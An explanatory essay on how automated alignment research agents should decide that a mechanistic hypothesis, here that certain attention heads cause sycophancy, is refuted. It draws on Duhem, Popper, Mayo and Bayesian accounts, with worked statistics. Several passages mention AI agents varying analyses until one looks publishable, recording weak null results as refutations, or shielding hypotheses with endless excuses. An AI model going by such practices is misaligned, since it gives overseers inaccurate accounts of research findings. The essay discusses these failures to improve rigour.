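# When an automated alignment research agent should treat a mechanistic hypothesis as refuted

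## What the agent has to decide, and the terms of the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers guess what some part of a language model does, interfere with that part, and check whether the model's output changes as the guess implies. AI systems now do some of this work. An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses or methods, runs experiments and decides what to try next with little human input. Many of its ideas fail, and after each failure it has to decide whether to carry on and, if it gives up, what to record about the idea. The hard case is a mechanistic hypothesis, which is a claim about which internal parts or processes of a model produce a given behaviour. The agent has to decide what kind of failure, and how much of it, justifies recording such a claim as false.

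### What existing agents do with a failed idea

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported on nine agents, all running its model Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues score each idea by the "performance gap recovered". If the weak teacher performs at level w, the strong model trained on correct labels at s, and the strong model trained by the new method at m, the score is (m − w)/(s − w). A score of 0 means no gain over the teacher, and 1 means the method did as well as training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days,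 for about $18,000.

Each agent proposes an idea, writes the code, sends its predictions to a remote server, receives a score, and posts its findings to a forum that the other eight can read. Wen and colleagues prescribe no order of work, because a fixed sequence of steps made results worse in their development runs. Agents without one first ran quick experiments that needed little compute to test the premise of an idea, and committed to full training only if the premise held. Wen and colleagues also don't describe any score below which an agent must drop an idea. The closest they come is comparing the agents with evolutionary search, a simpler procedure that selects and varies ideas by score alone. If an idea scores badly because the gradients, the quantities that steer training, grow out of control, evolutionary search might abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training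 logs, correct the settings and run the idea again. This is sensible advice, but it only gives the agent a reason to continue after a failure and includes no criterion for when to stop.

A search for methods doesn't need that point, since a poor method just ranks low. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the successor system of August 2026 to tackle ten kinds of misbehaviour. The system also ranks methods by score, and it ends a run after 48 hours or when scores level off. Explanations have no such ranking. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that produces explanations. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and receives one component of a model at a time, usually an attention head, a small unit that moves information from one position in a text to another. Earlier research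 has already tied the component to some task, and the agent has to say what the component does there. It can look at which words the head attends to and which output words the head's activity favours. It can also use activation patching, which replaces the component's output with the output from a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes.

In every round, the agent reads the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses that could explain them (its written instructions specify two to five), and orders new experiments. It stops when it names a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments, which happens after 4.5 rounds on average. The instructions call for experiments that "refine or falsify" its hypotheses, but set no threshold for either. The condition for stopping is the agent's own belief that a hypothesis is proved. The agent drops a less successful hypothesis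 by leaving it off the next list, without stating whether it was refuted.

The notes on patching come closest to a rule. Haklay and colleagues tell the agent that if patching leaves the probability of the correct word unchanged, either the component has no influence on that word or both prompts happened to put the same relevant information into it. They thus warn that a null result, an experiment that does not detect the predicted effect, need not count against the hypothesis. They suggest trying several other pairs of prompts, but leave the agent to decide how many are enough.

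*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent, HyVE, that takes the opposite approach. After each test, HyVE must answer either "support" or "refute". An absent or unclear effect counts as refutation: "If the result is ambiguous, prefer refute." The refuted claim then becomes a constraint in HyVE's instructions for its next hypothesis, and HyVE can propose at most three hypotheses per component.

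This rule, which treats doubt as refutation, guards well against accepting false explanations, but it can also reject true ones. When HyVE ran on GPT-5.4, human raters judged its experimental plans the soundest of the four models tested, yet only 52% of its code executions finished without an error. The agent gets five attempts to run its code and must then draw a conclusion from whatever it has, so the rule can cause a programming mistake to be recorded as a fact about the model under study. Khan and colleagues want incomplete and failed experiments to remain visible to human reviewers, but a two-way verdict hides them.

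### The running example

In an invented example, a language model agrees with users' false claims in 60% of test conversations. An agent proposes that a certain set of attention heads causes this by carrying the user's stated opinion to the point where the model forms its answer. If the agent is right, switching those heads off should cut the rate from 60% to 40%.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and they call the intervention ablation, which means removing or replacing the output of part of a model to see what changes. Two papers report real experiments of this kind. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a small set of early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry the user's opinion. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement on science questions and barely changed accuracy when no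 opinion was present. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, selected heads in Gemma-2-2B by a different criterion, and ablating them raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. According to Pandey, these heads carry a signal that the user's statement is wrong, and without it the model more often agrees. If an agent ablated a set containing both kinds of head, the two effects could cancel and leave the sycophancy rate at 60%.

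So the fall to 40% does not follow from the hypothesis alone. It also needs auxiliary assumptions, a term for anything besides the hypothesis that must hold for the prediction to follow. In the example they include at least these:

- The code switches off the intended heads at the intended place in the text. Pandey had to guard against a silent shift of position that arises when the software that cuts text into units merges neighbouring spaces.
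- Ablation removes the opinion signal and little else. Both studies checked this by measuring accuracy on questions without pressure from a user.
- The set of heads is complete enough. Chen and colleagues found the opinion signal spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma models than in Llama, so a handful that suffices in one model may leave much of the signal in place in another.
- No other part of the model takes over the work of the missing heads.
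- The test conversations call on this mechanism. In the Llama model, the ten most influential early heads stayed largely the same (eight of ten) through three changes in how the user stated an opinion. When the user offered no answer and only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten.
- The model knows the right answer, and the scoring recognises agreement. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without an opinion and wrongly with one; otherwise plain ignorance would pass for sycophancy.
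- The predicted size is right. That the heads cause agreement implies some fall in the rate. Twenty points is a further guess about how much of the agreement runs through them.

If the rate stays at 60%, either the hypothesis or an item on this list is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem. Pandey replaced the output of the shared heads with its average and found the expected effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, but not in one with 70 billion. Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy, with other parts of the larger model doing the same job, and bases the claim about large models on other interventions that worked. The explanation is plausible, and the other interventions support it. But an agent that is allowed to appeal to redundancy after every failed ablation will never have to give up a hypothesis about attention heads.

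### Refuted, set aside, inconclusive

A hypothesis is refuted when the agent judges it false on the evidence, so that others may rely on its being false. It is set aside when the agent stops working on it without judging whether it is true. The agent can do this for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a spent budget or a more promising idea. Evidence is inconclusive when it does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. The agent can, and often should, set a hypothesis aside because the evidence is inconclusive, but it must not treat a hypothesis as refuted on either of these grounds.

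The weak-to-strong project produced a null result that its researchers treated as inconclusive. Wen and colleagues report that one of the agents' best methods gained half a point, within the noise, when tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which used a simple scoring method and evaluated a single idea. That reading is fair, but an experiment this weak also gives no reason to believe that the method works at production scale.

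A single researcher may remember whether a hypothesis was false or they just stopped working on it, but agents record this difference in a log. Wen and colleagues value their agents' logs because they preserve every negative result and dead end, which provides training data for later agents and helps the next researcher avoid the same failures. If the log does not separate the two verdicts, one agent's hasty null result can lead every agent that reads the forum, or is later trained on it, to abandon a research direction.

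### Alpha, beta and power

The agent in the example can make two errors. False support is accepting the hypothesis when the heads have nothing to do with sycophancy, and its long-run rate is alpha. False refutation is rejecting the hypothesis when the heads do produce the agreement, and its long-run rate is beta. Both rates describe how the agent's rule performs over repeated use, and neither is the probability that a particular verdict is mistaken.

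Suppose the agent scores 100 conversations with the heads on and 100 different ones with the heads off. It sets alpha at 5%, meaning it declares support if a fall in the rate at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance at most 5% of the time if the heads were irrelevant. In this experiment, that requires a fall of about 12 percentage points.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. If switching the heads off lowers the rate from 60% to 40%, the experiment just described has a power of about 89%. The power drops to about 64% with 50 conversations in each condition, and to roughly one in three with 20.

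Beta depends on what the agent does with its null results. If it treats them all as refutations, beta equals one minus the power, which is how textbooks usually define it. With 20 conversations per condition, such an agent would reject about two of every three true hypotheses of this kind. If the agent instead records some null results as inconclusive, beta falls, but more questions stay open.

All these figures are valid only if the auxiliary assumptions hold. If a bug leaves the heads switched on, the experiment will give a null result about 95% of the time, however many conversations the agent scores.

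### Why a non-significant result does not refute

An ordinary significance test takes "no effect" as the claim under test. The agent calculates how often chance alone would produce a fall at least as large as the one it observed, and rejects "no effect" if that would happen rarely. Otherwise, it has only failed to reject "no effect". The effect may be absent, or the experiment may be too small to distinguish it from noise.

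To refute the hypothesis, the agent has to put the hypothesis itself in the place of the claim under test, and for that the hypothesis needs a minimum size. The smallest effect of interest is the weakest effect that would still count as the hypothesis being right, fixed before the experiment. Say that the agent sets it at 10 points. The claim under test is now "switching the heads off lowers the rate by at least 10 points", and the agent may reject it if the observed fall is too small to be a plausible product of such an effect. Here are three possible results, with each test run at the 5% level:

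| Conversations per condition | Rate, heads on and off | Fall in points (95% interval) | "No effect" | "A fall of at least 10 points" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% and 50% | 10 (−9 to 29) | not rejected | not rejected |
| 500 | 60% and 58% | 2 (−4 to 8) | not rejected | rejected |
| 2,000 | 60% and 56% | 4 (1 to 7) | rejected | rejected |

With 50 conversations, the data are consistent with both no effect and the full 20-point fall, so the experiment is inconclusive. With 500, the ordinary test is still non-significant, but the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more. Under HyVE's instructions, the agent would write "refute" in both cases. With 2,000, the ordinary test is significant, and an agent that relied on it alone would report support for the hypothesis even though the data rule out the effect it predicts.

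The hypothesis can be refuted only if it specifies a minimum effect size. No finite experiment can exclude "the heads have some effect", because however narrow the interval around zero, some smaller effect still fits inside it. The agent must choose the minimum before seeing the result. Otherwise, after seeing a fall of 4 points, it could decide that 4 points was what it had meant. Equivalence tests, which aim to show that an effect is too small to matter, also rely on a minimum chosen in advance.

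Reversing the test also changes which error it controls. Rejecting "at least 10 points" at the 5% level limits beta to 5% for effects of that size or larger, whereas the ordinary test limited alpha to 5%. The reversed test does not protect the agent against a faulty auxiliary assumption. The 500-conversation result shows that this intervention, run with this code on these prompts, did not lower the rate by 10 points, but the agent still has to decide whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is wrong.

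There are five views on what more the agent needs before it may write "refuted". Advocates of severe testing accept a refutation only from a test that would very probably have exposed an error if there were one. Bayesians divide the blame for a failed prediction between the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions, according to how probable each was beforehand and how well each accounts for the failure. Philosophers who judge whole lines of research hold that no single failure refutes anything, and ask whether the repairs made after each failure have led to new predictions that came true. Statisticians who use fixed error rates want the agent, before the first experiment, to choose alpha, beta and a schedule for checking the data, and then to follow the resulting rule. Proponents of anytime-valid methods let the agent check the data as often as it likes and stop once the evidence suffices,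 provided its measure of evidence stays valid under such stopping.

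## The view that only a severe test can refute

Advocates of severe testing start from the exact logical form of Duhem's problem. Let H be the hypothesis that the chosen heads cause the model's sycophancy, and let O be the predicted result, a fall of at least 10 points when the agent switches them off. If H implied O without help, the absence of O would refute H:

> If H, then O. Not O. Therefore, not H.

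But the prediction also depends on the seven auxiliary assumptions listed earlier, A1 to A7, so only a weaker inference is valid:

> If H and A1 and … and A7, then O. Not O. Therefore, at least one of H, A1, …, A7 is false.

There are 256 ways to mark eight statements true or false. The failed prediction excludes only the one in which all eight are true. H is still true in 127 of the remaining 255.

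### Duhem's claim and Quine's

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment in physics can refute a group of hypotheses but never a single one. One of his examples is Otto Wiener's test of Franz Neumann's claim that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. If Neumann was right, two crossing beams should have produced light and dark bands on Wiener's photographic plate. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that the result was consistent with Neumann's claim if brightness depends on potential energy instead.

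Duhem did not extend the argument to every science. He thought the logic was simple in physiology, and his example closely resembles an ablation. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of a spinal nerve carry the signals for movement cuts one of them and expects some part of the body to lose movement but keep sensation. But Duhem granted that a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer assumes that the physics behind it is correct. An agent that ablates attention heads similarly assumes that its software works correctly.

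Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went much further than Duhem: "Any statement can be held true come what may", provided we change enough of our other beliefs, if necessary by pleading hallucination or revising a law of logic. For Quine, experience tests the whole of science at once. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, accepts this as a point of pure logic but finds it less plausible than Duhem's claim as an account of testing. He notes that the astronomers who compared Newton's theory with the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but none about how bees make honey. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, likewise denies that Duhem's argument lets anyone save any hypothesis by adjustments elsewhere. Duhem's version gives the agent a limited list of assumptions to check, which it can work through, whereas Quine's makes the list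 endless.

Duhem left the choice of which assumption to reject to what he called good sense. After Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the theory that light consists of particles, although he could have kept it by changing another assumption. But good sense is hard to write into an agent's instructions, and Duhem himself sometimes judged theories badly. Gillies points out that Duhem rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

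### Popper's rules

The philosopher Karl Popper (1934), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, relied on rules of method instead. One rule is that researchers should treat a theory as refuted only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not a stray result. *AIGS* (2024) describes an early research system that applies a similar rule. Its "FalsificationAgent" removes one factor from a method and runs the original and altered experiments several times before judging whether the claimed principle holds. Repetition protects against chance results, but not against a bug that leaves the heads switched on.

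Popper's other rule is that researchers may save a theory from a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption only if the change makes the theory more testable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he required such changes to aim at new falsifiable predictions, but recognised that scientists keep a theory despite failed predictions when they have no better alternative.

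Gillies retells the standard example from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier then tried to explain a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory.

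Both rescues satisfied Popper's rule, since each predicted a planet in a particular place. The rule excludes empty excuses but cannot determine in advance where the fault lies. For the agent, "other heads took over" is an empty excuse. It becomes permissible if the agent names those heads and predicts that the sycophancy rate will fall once it switches off both them and the original heads.

### Mayo's requirement

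The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, treats finding the fault behind an anomaly as a separate research task. On her account, an anomaly counts against a theory only once the evidence rules out an error in the auxiliary assumptions as its cause, which requires those assumptions to have passed severe tests. A claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced disagreement if the claim were false. If the agent's code finishes without an error message, that agrees with the claim that the code switched off the right heads. But code that switches off the wrong heads usually finishes without an error message too, so this is not a severe test of the claim.

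The agent can sometimes calculate how severe a check is. Say that the heads really account for 10 points of the sycophancy rate, but a bug leaves them on in a fifth of the conversations. The rate then falls by only 8 points, which is just compatible with the earlier 500-conversation result, whose interval reached 8. If the agent inspects the heads' outputs in 10 randomly chosen conversations, it will miss this bug 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10), compared with about 0.1% if it inspects 30. Rarer bugs are harder to catch but also explain less of the missing effect.

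For Mayo, the claim that an auxiliary assumption is false, and that its falsity caused the anomaly, must also pass a severe test. She therefore distinguishes having grounds to blame an auxiliary from merely lacking grounds to clear it. If the agent has never inspected the heads' outputs, it can neither refute H nor justifiably record "failed because of a bug". If it inspects them, finds the heads still on, and sees the sycophancy rate drop after a repair, it has grounds to blame the code. Mayo draws this distinction when criticising the philosopher Jon Dorling, whose method of dividing blame by probability can blame an auxiliary on the evidence of the anomaly alone.

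Her historical example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington and others blamed a distorted mirror and supported this explanation with a detailed analysis of the data. Eddington's strong support for Einstein made his opponents examine the argument more closely, but it was not part of the evidence. Scientists who disagreed about Einstein could still settle what had happened to the mirror. Likewise, an agent should be able to check its code without relying on its confidence in the hypothesis it proposed.

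### A procedure for the running example

Mayo does not discuss AI agents, but her requirement and Popper's rules together suggest a procedure. Suppose the agent has the 500-conversation result, which rules out a fall of 10 points or more.

1. Before the first run, the agent records the smallest effect of interest, the auxiliary assumptions, and a check for each of them. Fixing the effect at 10 points settles the assumption about size.
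2. The agent repeats the experiment on new conversations. If the data no longer exclude a 10-point fall, the verdict is inconclusive.
3. It reads back the heads' outputs in 30 or more randomly chosen conversations, which clears the assumption that the code switches off the right heads in the right place.
4. It gives the scoring program two sets of transcripts in which it already knows that the rates of agreement are 60% and 40%. It also confirms that the model answers the questions correctly when the user offers no opinion. These checks clear the assumptions about scoring and about the model's knowledge.
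5. It runs the whole experiment on a case with a known answer, as a positive control. The heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues ablated in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provide one. If the agent cannot reproduce the resulting fall in sycophancy, its code, conversations or scoring are at fault. Success supports all three together, but the agent must still check that users in its own test conversations state opinions in the same way.
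6. It switches off an equal number of randomly chosen heads, and measures accuracy on questions without pressure from a user. If sycophancy moves or accuracy drops, general damage may be hiding the predicted fall. It also switches off parts of its chosen set separately, in case some heads raise sycophancy and others lower it. Together these checks clear the assumption that the ablation removes the opinion signal and little else.
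7. With the heads off, it looks for the user's opinion at the point where the model forms its answer. It can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, after confirming that the probe finds the opinion when the heads are on. If the opinion has disappeared, the set was complete enough and no other part has taken over. If the opinion is still there, it may be arriving through heads that the agent missed or through a replacement, or the chosen heads may never have carried it. The verdict stays inconclusive until the agent has tested these possibilities.

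The agent may record H as refuted only if every check succeeds and the data still exclude a 10-point fall. If a check exposes a fault, the agent has grounds to blame the auxiliary assumption being checked. It then repairs the fault and starts again, and the earlier null result no longer counts against H. If the agent could not run a check, or ran one too weak to catch a fault that matters, the evidence is inconclusive and the agent may set H aside. HyVE instead treats every ambiguous result as a refutation.

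### The regress and the delay

Every check has its own assumptions. The probe might respond to the topic of a conversation instead of the user's opinion, and the prepared transcripts might be easier to score than real ones. *Falsification and refutation* points out that anyone can challenge an auxiliary hypothesis just as they challenged the theory, and so on without end. Popper's solution is the basic statement, a simple report of observation that researchers agree to accept and use to test everything else.

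Mayo relies less on agreement. The philosopher Ronald Giere observed that scientists usually know their instruments far better than the subject they study with them, and Mayo extends this to every experimental tool. Researchers can draw on known errors and ways to detect them without assuming anything about the theory in dispute. On this reply, checking an auxiliary leads from a contested claim to less contested ones, and the agent can stop before it reaches certainty.

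This works better for some of the seven assumptions than for others. The agent can check whether the right heads were off, and whether the scoring recognises agreement, without assuming anything about what makes the model sycophantic. But whether other heads take over depends on the model's mechanism, and researchers may know no more about that than about H itself. Here the agent is like Duhem's physicist, who needs physical theory to read his own instruments. The agent may then be unable to run a severe test, and the verdict could stay inconclusive for a long time.

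A second complaint is that Mayo's requirement delays verdicts. She accepts that scientists won't know for a while what to blame for some anomalies, and counts it as an advantage that her account doesn't force them to pick something. She claims only that scientists often manage to probe the errors they need to. The delay also does less harm than it seems to, because the agent can still set H aside at any time.

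The more serious risk is that an agent keeps adding to the list of auxiliary assumptions. Mayo's requirement alone doesn't limit how many a defender may name, so an agent could protect H indefinitely by naming one more untested assumption each time. Recording the list in advance helps, and Popper's rule about rescues can cover late additions. Under that rule, a new assumption delays refutation only if it comes with a prediction that the agent can test.

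### Proposals for AI agents

Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends much of this to automated researchers, citing Mayo. When an observation conflicts with a prediction, King wants the agent to consider whether the fault lies in the hypothesis, an auxiliary assumption, the procedure, the instrument, the sample or the analysis, or whether the observation is a rare event under a correct model. The agent should not assume that every discrepancy refutes the theory, or that every failure is technical. The best next step may be a quality-control experiment, such as a positive control or a repetition on different equipment. King also wants evidence that each action took place. A log entry that a robot dispensed 100 microlitres is weaker evidence than a balance reading, much as an ablation command is weaker evidence than the heads' actual outputs. King adds that inconclusive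 results should stay explicitly marked as inconclusive. These principles are sensible, but King does not specify how strong a check must be before it rules out a faulty assumption.

*TianJi-Environ* (2026) describes an agent for atmospheric research that already distinguishes between such verdicts. In one study, radiation and other variables changed as its hypothesis predicted, but the effect on ozone was weak and some of the necessary measurements were missing. In another, the simulation never produced the disturbance in black carbon (soot) that the hypothesis was about, so the system recorded the mechanism as untested rather than disproved. All 76 recorded actions in that study had succeeded, so a log of successful commands would not have revealed the problem.

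*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in evaluating whether AI systems can discover scientific laws. It counts a wrong law as evidence about an agent's reasoning, but excludes runs that crashed and answers the scoring software could not read. During development, some completed answers caused trouble only because they contained superscripts or a different notation for derivatives.

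Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, worry more about false support. Agents can now produce plausible analyses with almost no effort, and can keep varying them until one looks publishable. Fa and Culjak therefore propose a "falsification-first standard" for claims that rest on existing data. Under this standard, an agent should search for ways its claim could fail, and a result is incomplete without the best attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time, but an agent that analyses data quickly can also try to refute its own analysis without much delay. This weakens the complaint about delay, at least for checks that need only computing.

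Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents can reach opposite conclusions. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent found that people with vitamin D levels 10 units higher had depression scores 0.045 points lower on average (95% interval, 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second reported no evidence of an association. Its estimate for the same 10-unit difference was 0.005 points higher (interval, 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher).

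That interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second agent had not contradicted the first one's finding. Its analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. A falsification-first standard could reward weak tests, since an agent told to break a claim can always run one and report that the effect is missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies the same gap in current systems, which automatically calculate significance but not whether the test was appropriate or had enough power. An agent told to attack hypotheses must therefore also meet Mayo's requirement by showing, before it reports a refutation, that its test would have found the effect if it existed.

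## The view that blame should be divided by probability

Mayo asks the agent to withhold blame until a severe check has located the fault, whereas Bayesians let every result shift the agent's confidence at once, by an amount that the laws of probability fix. The agent starts with a prior for each possibility, which is its probability before the experiment. Each possibility also has a likelihood, which is how probable the result would be if that possibility were true. Using Bayes's theorem, the agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This gives the posteriors, its probabilities after the experiment.

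Write h for the hypothesis, a for the claim that all the auxiliary assumptions hold, and e for the result that contradicts the prediction. Since h and a together exclude e, three combinations remain: h is true and a false, h is false and a true, or both are false. Only the first of these makes h true, so

> P(h | e) = P(e | h, not a) × P(h, not a) / P(e)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(e) is the sum of prior times likelihood over the three combinations. The formula for a is the same, except that its numerator uses the combination in which only a is true.

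### The moon's acceleration

Jon Dorling made this calculation famous in 1979 with an example from astronomy, which he discussed again in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The moon appeared to be gradually speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this. John Couch Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected calculation no longer matched the observations, yet astronomers barely lost confidence in Newton's theory. Instead, they gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too weak to matter. Astronomers timed the moon by the Earth's rotation, so if the Earth was slowing down, the moon would seem to speed up.

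Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis a prior of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. He judged the anomaly to be 50 times more likely if the auxiliary was false than if the auxiliary was true and Newton's theory was false.

| Newton's theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
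| true | false | 0.36 | 50 | 18 | 0.897 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory drops from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis drops from 0.6 to 0.003. So a researcher can remain almost as confident in a theory after a failed prediction without being dogmatic.

The result depends mostly on the factor of 50, which Dorling had physical reasons for choosing. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, so they could not produce a lasting acceleration either. Rivals in which gravity takes time to travel tended to produce an acceleration that was far too large. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the probability assigned to Newton's rivals belonged to theories that would give an effect of the right kind. A disturbance of the Earth's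 rotation could give such an effect under any theory of gravity.

When rival theories do predict the result that contradicts a theory, the theory loses much more probability. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Nearly every competing theory predicted that they would rise, so when they rose, blaming an auxiliary assumption could not prevent a large drop in the probability of Marx's theory.

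The sycophancy example resembles Marx's case more than Newton's. If the chosen heads have nothing to do with the model's agreement, switching them off should leave the rate at 60%. The same is true if the cause lies in other heads or in another kind of component. A null result is therefore about as probable if the hypothesis is false as it is if the ablation went wrong, so the agent cannot expect its hypothesis to lose as little probability as Newton's theory did.

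### Strevens's formula

The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that Dorling's posteriors mix two effects of the anomaly. The first is the refutation that Duhem's problem is about, since the anomaly shows that Newton's theory and the auxiliary are not both true. The second is that the anomaly favours some of the remaining combinations over others, in this case by 50 to 1. This second effect would count against the auxiliary even if nobody had combined it with Newton's theory to make a prediction.

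To isolate the refutation, Strevens replaces the full evidence with the bare fact that h and a are not both true. The probability that h is true and a false is P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)]. The probability that they are not both true is 1 − P(h) × P(a | h). Dividing the first by the second gives

> P(h | not both h and a) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(h) × P(a | h)]

With Dorling's priors, the refutation alone lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.78, and that of the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or about 0.13. Adding the 50-to-1 likelihoods reproduces Dorling's figures. Newton's theory regains nearly all of the 12 percentage points it lost, and the auxiliary falls further, to 0.003.

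The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The refutation multiplies the odds on h by the probability, given h, that at least one auxiliary assumption fails. An agent that is nearly certain of its auxiliaries multiplies by a number close to zero, so almost all the blame falls on the hypothesis. If it thinks there was an even chance that at least one of them failed, it only halves the odds.

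Suppose the agent in the running example gives its hypothesis a prior of 0.5 and assigns a probability of 0.7 to all seven auxiliary assumptions holding. The agent can be confident in each assumption and still arrive at 0.7. If the seven are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95 to the power of 7, or about 0.7. When the predicted fall does not appear, the probability of the hypothesis drops to 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.23, and the probability that all the auxiliaries hold drops from 0.7 to about 0.54. The hypothesis is now probably false, but an agent that recorded it as refuted would have a nearly one in four chance of being wrong.

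This calculation treats the null result as impossible if the hypothesis and all the auxiliaries are true, but in a statistical experiment it is only improbable. With 500 conversations per condition, the test would rule out a 10-point fall at most 5% of the time if the fall were real, and about 94% of the time if the heads were irrelevant or had stayed on. Using these likelihoods raises the posterior for the hypothesis from 0.23 to 0.25.

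### The dispute over the formula

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited*, replied that Strevens had simplified the problem too much. His formula gives the correct posterior for h only if the actual evidence affects h in the same way as the bare fact that h and a are not both true. This requires the evidence to be as probable when h is true and a is false as when h is false. If we require the same for a, the evidence must be equally probable under all three remaining combinations of h and a. In the moon example the likelihoods are 50, 1 and 50, so the condition fails badly.

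Strevens answered that they had mistaken his purpose. He meant the formula to measure only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from the refutation, and a scientist can add the other parts separately. That is a fair defence of the formula, but an agent deciding whether its hypothesis is false needs the total effect. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two Bayesian solutions and favours Dorling's over Strevens's.

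The two methods also agree on crucial experiments, in which the theory's main rivals predict the observed result. In these cases, the formula in Dorling's 1982 paper reduces to multiplying the odds on the theory by the probability that the auxiliary is false, which is Strevens's formula for an independent auxiliary. A flat null result after an ablation is such a case, so the agent can use the simpler formula without much error.

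The agent should go back to the full formula when the result is something other than "no change". If it saw sycophancy rise sharply, as Pandey did, that would count against the hypothesis more than a failed prediction alone, because a bug that left the heads on would not raise the rate. If the rise is ten times more likely when the hypothesis is false than when it is true and an auxiliary has failed, the posterior is about 0.03, whereas Strevens's formula would give 0.23.

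The correction can also favour the hypothesis. Dorling cites the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the predicted one by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the theory, because without such currents there was little reason to expect any such effect. In the 2,000-conversation example, switching off the heads lowered sycophancy by 4 points, which contradicts the claim that it falls by at least 10. But the 4-point fall is hard to explain if the heads are irrelevant, and easier to explain if they matter and the code left many of them on. A Bayesian agent would therefore consider a faulty ablation more likely than if sycophancy had not changed.

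### Mayo's charge that the method works in reverse

Mayo calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem because the philosopher already knows which claim the scientists blamed and finds probabilities that lead to the same verdict. A scientist who swapped the roles of the theory and the auxiliary throughout would reach the opposite verdict, giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.003 and the auxiliary 0.897. The calculation cannot show which scientist is right, so Duhem's problem becomes the problem of justifying the probabilities.

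Dorling had already answered a narrower form of the charge. If we swap the priors, giving Newton's theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, but keep the likelihoods the same, the posteriors are 0.56 and 0.067. The auxiliary still takes the blame, even though it started out more probable. If the theory starts at 0.9 and the auxiliary at 0.99, they end at 0.75 and 0.165. How well the rivals explain the anomaly determines the result, and scientists can debate that with arguments about physics, as Dorling does.

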